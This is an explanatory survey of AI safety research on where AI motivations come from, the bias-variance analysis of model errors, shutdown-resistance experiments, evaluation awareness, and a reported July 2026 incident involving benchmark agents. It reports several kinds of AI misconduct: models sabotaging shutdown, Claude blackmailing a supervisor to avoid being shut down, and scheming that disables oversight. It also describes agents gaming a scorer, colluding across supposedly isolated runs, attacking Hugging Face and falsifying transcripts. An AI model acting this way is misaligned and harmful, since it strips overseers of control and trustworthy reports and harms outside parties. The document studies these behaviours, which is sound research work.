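The models so far either choose an agent's goal at random or take it as given. Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) tries to explain where goals come from. It starts from the observation that training selects behaviour. A motivation is therefore more likely to influence an agent after training if the actions it causes during training lead the training process to keep it.

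In a 2026 clarification, Mallen draws the model as a causal graph. A pattern of thought causes actions, the actions have consequences such as passing a test or earning reward, and some consequences lead developers to deploy a system that still contains the pattern. A pattern can survive if its goal is any point along this chain. Suppose developers train an agent to write programs and reward it when the tests pass, but the tests are easy to pass without writing a correct program.

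| Motivation | Why it fools the tests in training | What it may do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | It wants a high score | Finds new ways to get a high score, perhaps by manipulating whoever gives it |
| Scheming | It wants developers to deploy it, because it needs power for a long-term goal | Disables oversight, or influences how later models are trained |
| A bundle of habits | It has learned to make tests pass and to please users | Repeats these habits, and is unlikely to pursue very unfamiliar strategies |

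All three agents behave identically in training, so no amount of this kind of training data could tell them apart. As in Zhao's work on repeated runs, this is a problem of identification, and the answer has to come from something other than this data. If training multiplies each motivation's weight according to how well it scores, equal scores leave the relative weights unchanged, so a motivation that began with 1% of the weight ends with 1%. But a small, steady difference in scores would add up. If scheming reduced an agent's weight relative to the others by 1% in each of 100 rounds of selection, because the agent put effort into distant plans, its relative weight would fall to about 37% of its starting value.

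Researchers can also look for situations outside training in which the motivations lead to different actions. For example, a reward-seeker and a schemer might act differently when sabotage would bring the agent more power later but no reward now. The motivation also matters when interpreting an agent that cheats on tests. Mallen would be quite concerned if the agent cheated out of a coherent desire for reward, since a more powerful agent with that desire could satisfy it in more dangerous ways. A habit that training had tuned to a particular kind of test would be less likely to develop into a competent plan for taking over.

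This model's conclusion about power is more conditional than the theorem's, because it depends on what motivates the AI. Schemers seek power by definition, and reward-seekers have reason to seek it if it would bring more reward. An AI driven by a bundle of habits might have no plan that power would help. Mallen compares these differences to those among people, who vary in how much they care about status, risk and new ideas. Evolution favoured each of these motivations in some of our ancestors, and they now lead people into very different careers.

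### Reflection

The model leaves out culture, which Mallen says explains much of human motivation that natural selection does not. He expects cultural processes to shape AI agents too, once the agents are stable enough to take part. The model also omits reflection, in which an agent thinks about its own motivations and changes them. Mallen says reflection may be the dominant cause of what AI systems want. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also expects reflection to be among the main influences on powerful systems, but still finds the model useful.

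Suppose an agent has learned both to make tests pass and to tell users the truth, and these habits never conflicted in training. After deployment, it notices that they conflict and reasons about which one it cares about. It might decide that passing tests was only a way to be useful, and stop cheating. Or it might conclude that it was selected for high scores and should pursue them consistently. Selection during training doesn't determine which conclusion the agent will reach, since neither line of reasoning affected its score. Reflection could therefore turn a harmless set of habits into a goal that gives the agent reasons to seek power, or it could remove such a goal.

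Mallen considers the model useful mainly in the short and medium term. In Musgrave's terms, this restricts the model to systems that don't yet reflect much, without claiming that reflection has a negligible effect. It may be hard to tell from outside when a system has passed that limit. Another commenter asked what happens when agents keep learning after deployment. This would blur the line between training and deployment that the model depends on, and researchers would have to specify which moment of deployment they were trying to predict.

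Mallen also observes that present systems tend to fail in very long contexts, where they accumulate errors more often than they correct them. Such an agent may have no goal stable enough to reflect on. Turner's theorem, Krakovna and Kramar's extension and the idea of a schemer all assume that an agent pursues a goal consistently, which real agents may not do.

### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

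error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that says 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but its average is right, so all the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

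They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that reason before answering. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (difficult science) and MMLU (general knowledge), software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the split based on probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results. On SWE-bench they recorded which of each task's tests the model's program passed.

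Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting the researchers tested. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although almost equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked the same open-ended question about being disconnected.

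Model size had mixed effects on consistency. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, they became more accurate on all groups of MMLU questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, famous people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. Those judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent.

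As the theory predicts, averaging E independent answers from o4-mini divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. If variance starts as half of the error, averaging 32 answers reduces it to about 3% of the remaining error. An agent can't average actions it can't undo, such as sending an email. Allowing models more reasoning also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4, but the effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts.

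Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems on complex tasks are likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They make an exception for badly specified rewards, though they believe their own tasks had no serious flaw of this kind. Where a reward is flawed, they worry that a more capable model would pursue it accurately, and that this systematic error would dominate as other errors shrank. Their results are therefore not evidence against the danger of optimising a poor proxy.

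### What the measure counts as random

RobertM's forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the share of a model's error due to variance is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent by this measure but still extremely competent. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepts the point about the broken program, but he thinks the first model would be preferable to one whose errors are mostly bias, because any unwanted goal it pursued would vary from run to run.

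SWE-bench's pass-or-fail results make the problem easy to calculate. If a model passes a test with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, of which bias contributes (1 − p)² and variance contributes p(1 − p). Error-incoherence, the share of the error that comes from variance, is therefore p. A model that fails a test once in a hundred runs has an error-incoherence of 99% on that test, regardless of what caused the failure.

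RobertM also complains that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer easily fits the framework as a case of bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. This is true of a schemer that acts the same way in every run, but a cautious one that sabotaged one program in a hundred, at moments it chose at random, would count as 99% incoherent even if it had fully planned each act of sabotage.

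Bias can mislead in the opposite direction, because it includes errors that come from inability. When GPT-5 repeated one of METR's tasks near its 50% time horizon, it usually got the same outcome each time. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its error-incoherence on all these tasks would be only about 17%. Most of its error would be systematic, probably because some tasks were too hard for it, and the figure is not evidence that it wanted to fail. RobertM also distinguishes a model that can't do something from one that is disposed not to.

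In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers wrote that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The team had not studied whether the errors within a single run fit together, which is closer to what people mean by pursuing a goal. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein stood by the paper but apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily. He expects measured trends to predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do.

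Others questioned what causes the trend. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments do not determine the conclusion. The comparison within each question partly addresses this worry because it holds difficulty fixed, but the experiments did not randomize reasoning length. A model may reason for longer because it is already confused. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but says that a single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

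Some commenters doubted that the trend would last, because AI companies are working hard to make agents pursue long tasks reliably. Sohl-Dickstein answered that companies are reducing the total error, but aren't putting meaningful effort into changing the proportions of bias and variance in it. Another commenter pointed out that an agent can become more capable without becoming more coherent. Google is arguably less coherent than it was with ten employees, but it is far more capable. A very capable agent could waste a lot of effort on conflicting aims and still overpower a more coherent but weaker one.

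### Power without a stable goal

An agent whose goal varies from run to run could still avoid shutdown fairly consistently. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, but in each run it adopts one of the four outcomes in the earlier example at random as its goal and pursues it competently. It shuts down in a quarter of its runs and settles into one of the three jobs in the rest. If people record only whether it shut down, variance accounts for 25% of its error. If they record which of the four states it ended in and use squared error, variance accounts for 50%. With 99 jobs instead of three, the figures are 1% and 50%. That agent looks very erratic to someone watching which job it does, but it refuses to shut down in 99 runs out of 100.

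This applies the swapping argument to the runs of one agent instead of to many possible agents. It has the same weakness, since a bonus for shutdown in every run would reverse the result. The agent must also keep its goal for long enough to act on it, which Hägele and colleagues did not measure. To find out, researchers would have to examine the steps within individual runs and check whether runs that end in different places share any, such as acquiring access that the task did not require.

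## Test scenarios as models of deployment

Researchers can also study how agents treat shutdown and power by putting a real AI model in an invented situation. Such a test is still an idealised model of the agent in deployment, doing real work for customers or staff. The test usually gives the agent a goal, a temptation to break a rule and a few tools. It leaves out most of a real workplace, such as colleagues who could answer a question, other software, and people who would suffer if something went wrong.

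Leaving these factors out makes it easier to see how the agent responds to the temptation. But as with Galileo's projectile, the result carries over to deployment only if the missing factors don't change the response. Since 2025, researchers have deliberately varied how clear the agent's instructions are and how much it suspects that it is in a test. They learned by accident how much other agents can affect the response.

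### A shutdown notice during a maths test

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave AI models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

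The researchers then told each model in advance to allow the shutdown. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged it in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that accepted the shutdown couldn't finish the problems, so Palisade tried four clearer wordings. Resistance fell, but codex-mini, another OpenAI model, still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

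In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda followed up with a similar test. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and read its reasoning.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
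| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the notice comes after it has finished the problems | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. No failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and none in 500 with up to about 0.6%. The 7% in the first row looks worse than Palisade's results partly because Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a stricter measure. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

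When Gemini was warned and still didn't comply, it always wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions are a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. They don't claim their wording would work everywhere, and they think the test shows a real risk of accidents, because small differences in wording had large effects.

Palisade later tested thirteen models, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports how often the three most capable ones resisted shutdown. Without an instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task lowered its rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took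 priority over "literally any other instruction".

Ambiguity seems a good explanation for the resistance of o3 and GPT-5, but a less convincing one for Grok 4, which still resisted in two thirds of runs after the researchers addressed the conflict directly. Thorstad adds that the experiments used a single task in which no model could do significant harm, and that the results for most of the other models might count as evidence against widespread resistance.

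### Finishing a task and wanting to survive

A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that clearer instructions don't remove the worrying reasoning. In the commenter's view, a model that works out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing a task, and acts on this, is doing what instrumental convergence predicts. A strong enough instruction may only outweigh that reasoning, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that might help with a goal. A co-author replied that resisting shutdown to finish the current task is narrower than a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the narrower behaviour explains all the results.

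The last row of the table supports the author's reply, since the models did not resist shutdown after finishing their tasks. The power-seeking theorem concerns agents that care about what they could do after shutdown, and these runs show no sign of that. But the commenter's worry doesn't depend on a separate wish to survive, because an unfinished task would give an agent a reason to resist shutdown for months if the task lasted that long.

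Palisade tested for a survival motive by telling the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Resistance rose substantially in every model tested. The researchers warned that this prompt was especially unrealistic and that the models probably took it for fiction.

A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested another explanation, that these models behave as if a hidden grader from their training were scoring them. The commenter wrote a prompt that awarded points for accepting shutdown. With this prompt, o3 avoided shutdown in none of 100 runs and codex-mini in one. When the commenter added a line about never running again, o3 and codex-mini avoided shutdown in none of 100 runs, and o4-mini in two. The commenter had adjusted the prompt using codex-mini and o4-mini, so the result for o3 is the most informative.

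The original test rested on the assumption that any misunderstanding of the instructions was, in Musgrave's terms, negligible. This was wrong for Gemini, because clearing up the misunderstanding raised its compliance from 7% to 100%.

### Blackmail and whether the model thinks it is real

In a third of the runs where Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, its reasoning also included the question of whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Gemini failed fewer times after a warning, but the question appeared in 89% of those failures.

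Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" had the same problem in a more dramatic scenario. Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The models did more to preserve themselves, including by blackmail, in runs where they wrote in their reasoning that the situation was real than in runs where they wrote that it was a test.

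The researchers did not control which runs contained which belief, so the runs may also have differed in other ways. This comparison is therefore not enough to establish that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail, or that tests underestimate blackmail.

For example, suppose half of a model's runs involve careful reasoning and half are hasty. In careful runs, the model calls the scenario a test 80% of the time and blackmails 10% of the time. In hasty runs, it calls the scenario a test 20% of the time and blackmails 70% of the time. Within each group, believing the scenario is a test has no effect on blackmail. Yet the model would blackmail in 58% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and in 22% of those where it called the scenario a test.

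The belief might also come after the decision. A model that is already inclined to refuse may add that the situation looks artificial. To find out whether the belief affects the decision, researchers have to change the belief themselves and keep everything else the same.

### Experiments that change the belief

Researchers can test whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by editing its written reasoning. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that removing statements about being in a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that inserting them reduced it. Researchers can also steer the model by strengthening or weakening a pattern of activity inside it. Hobbhahn describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where weakening a pattern associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less often and misbehave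 more.

Steering has its own weakness, because the pattern may do more than represent a belief about testing. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, measured how much this matters for refusing harmful requests. They found the 5,000 artificial neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model said it was being tested and the rest of its reasoning, then held these neurons at their usual level for the other sentences. Across several models and benchmarks, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from between 13% and 52% to at most 1.4%.

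One of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of statements about being tested explained only 4–10% of this drop. When the researchers preserved the neurons' direct contribution to refusing, about half of the lost refusals came back, although the model still hardly ever mentioned a test. The rest of the drop could partly reflect a change in the model's unstated belief that it is being tested, since the intervention also weakened an internal signal of that belief.

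Feng and colleagues therefore give a reason to discount earlier steering results, but they don't show that the belief is irrelevant. They studied refusals, and the proportions could differ for blackmail or shutdown.

Other controlled studies disagree with one another. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted or removed statements about testing in the reasoning of openly available models and found small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering changed safety-related behaviour in different directions in different models. So researchers have no standard way to correct a test result for the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

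### Suspicion that a model doesn't state

Researchers usually measure suspicion by counting how often a model mentions a test, which can miss a great deal. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being in a test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

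Someone who looked only at the first row would conclude that the newer model was less suspicious. The second row is imperfect too, because asking about testing may prompt a thought the model didn't have earlier.

Donnelly and colleagues also found that Qwen3.5-27B said it was being evaluated in 13.5% of its responses to the "Agentic Misalignment" scenarios and 9.5% of its responses to real users' conversations. The difference is small, even though the blackmail scenarios are far more contrived than ordinary conversation. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such statements from most openly available models in similar scenarios. By contrast, The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports a score of 60% for Kimi K2.6 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a version of Anthropic's test. The figures evidently depend on the model, the scenario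 and how researchers count.

Reading directly from the model's internal activity whether it believes it is being tested would avoid the problem, but nobody can yet do this reliably. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to print a particular symbol when it took a prompt for a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for detecting the belief before the symbol appeared, and none consistently did better than chance.

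Some developers compare how often a model mentions testing in safety tests and in deployment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a high rate in tests as a sign that the tests are contrived. It reports rates similar to those in deployment, except in tests of attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. This comparison can expose an unrealistic test, but the figures for Claude show that a low rate doesn't prove a test is realistic.

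*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. Gemini treated the shutdown notice as a puzzle, which fits the second possibility. But we don't know how often it had the same thought in runs where it complied, so we can't say that the thought made it resist.

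A model's suspicion that it is being tested also doesn't undermine the test if the same situation would make it suspicious in deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A request to guard a company's most sensitive files might look like a test even in deployment. Fake-looking email addresses would matter more, because a real company wouldn't have them.

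### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

Most staged tests also assume that each agent works alone and that its actions stay inside the test. This assumption failed at OpenAI in July 2026, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

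On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI had accidentally given many of these agents impossible tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them anyway. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but METR (2026) found that OpenAI's version of the benchmark made no such check. So the agents were acting partly on a mistaken model of the test.

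A researcher who believes that agents are isolated treats 1,200 agents as 1,200 repetitions of one experiment. For some purposes this makes little difference. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of discovering a weakness, there is a 70% chance that at least one will discover it, whether or not they can communicate. But only about one agent would be able to use the discovery if they are isolated, while all 1,200 could use it if they can communicate.

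The assumption also hid behaviour that can't appear in a test with only one agent. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give the others information. Agents also assigned work to one another, and one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. According to the investigators, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

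It is unclear how much the cooperation achieved. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR reports that some of the coordination may have distracted them. The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and did not examine similar message boards that agents had used in training since May. They also couldn't rule out having missed some altered records, because the agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts examined.

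The critics of sealed toy worlds warned about leaks that designers fail to foresee, and they were right to worry about this assumption. Deployed agents wouldn't necessarily behave in the same way, because impossible tasks and automatic scorers are much more common in tests than in offices. But the attack took place outside the test, so its consequences were real.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were impressed when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". They recorded the best examples and seldom asked how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then studied every recorded exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim,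 and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in studies of scheming, which they say rely on striking transcripts, often lack control conditions, describe models in human terms, and don't say clearly what would count against their hypothesis. In one experiment, the instructions told a model to achieve its goal and that "nothing else matters". The model then learned that its developers wanted something else and that it could disable an oversight mechanism to protect its goal. If the model disabled the mechanism, a reader couldn't tell whether it preferred that goal or was following an emphatic order. An obvious control would be to run the same scenario without the order.

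The criticism applies well to the first shutdown experiments, and the DeepMind study supplies some of the missing controls. It applies less well to the report on the July incident, which includes counts of messages and participants and describes its limits. Summerfield and colleagues want better evidence because they take seriously the danger that models may scheme.

### Showing that something can happen and estimating how often

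Defenders of staged tests can reply that a contrived test is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. One clear case of a model interfering with its own shutdown disproves the belief that models won't do this, however odd the situation. Engineers test for rare failures for a similar reason. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) call traditional tests crucial for stress-testing but argue that they reveal little about how often a model will misbehave.

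The reply is correct, but the researcher still has to describe the behaviour accurately. Nim certainly made the signs, but Terrace objected that they weren't sentences. Similarly, o3 certainly sabotaged the shutdown, so a model can do this when it has an unfinished task and no instruction about shutdown. But the runs don't show that a model can want to survive, because a model that only wanted to finish its task would have done the same.

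Estimating how often a behavior will occur in deployment requires knowing how often each situation arises and what the agent does in it. If a shutdown notice interrupted unfinished work in one session out of 100,000, and the agent resisted 79% of the time, as o3 did, it would resist in about eight sessions per million. If nine in ten of those interrupted sessions included clear instructions that cut resistance to 2%, the rate would fall to about one per million. That is far lower than 79%, but a billion sessions would still contain nearly a thousand cases. A staged test can at best provide the 79% figure, because it doesn't measure how often the situation occurs.

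Even in a real incident, the frequency of a behaviour depends on which agents one counts. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. They were more than half of the agents on the message board, but only a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had started.

Williams and colleagues try to measure directly how often a model gives bad replies. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, remove the last reply, and have an unreleased model write a new one. They use the share of bad replies as their forecast for deployment. This method restores much of what a staged test omits, including the ordinary mix of requests, and the model mentions testing about as often as it does in deployment.

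They tested the method on several GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, mainly because many of them hardly changed.

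The worst forecast was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and few from changes in what users asked. Even the real rate is about one in 2,800, so a hundred staged runs that matched deployment perfectly would have had a 97% chance of containing no cases.

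The main forecasts also cover one reply at a time and leave out conversations from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. They can estimate how often a chatbot will deceive a user about its tools, but not how often a group of agents will cooperate to attack a company.
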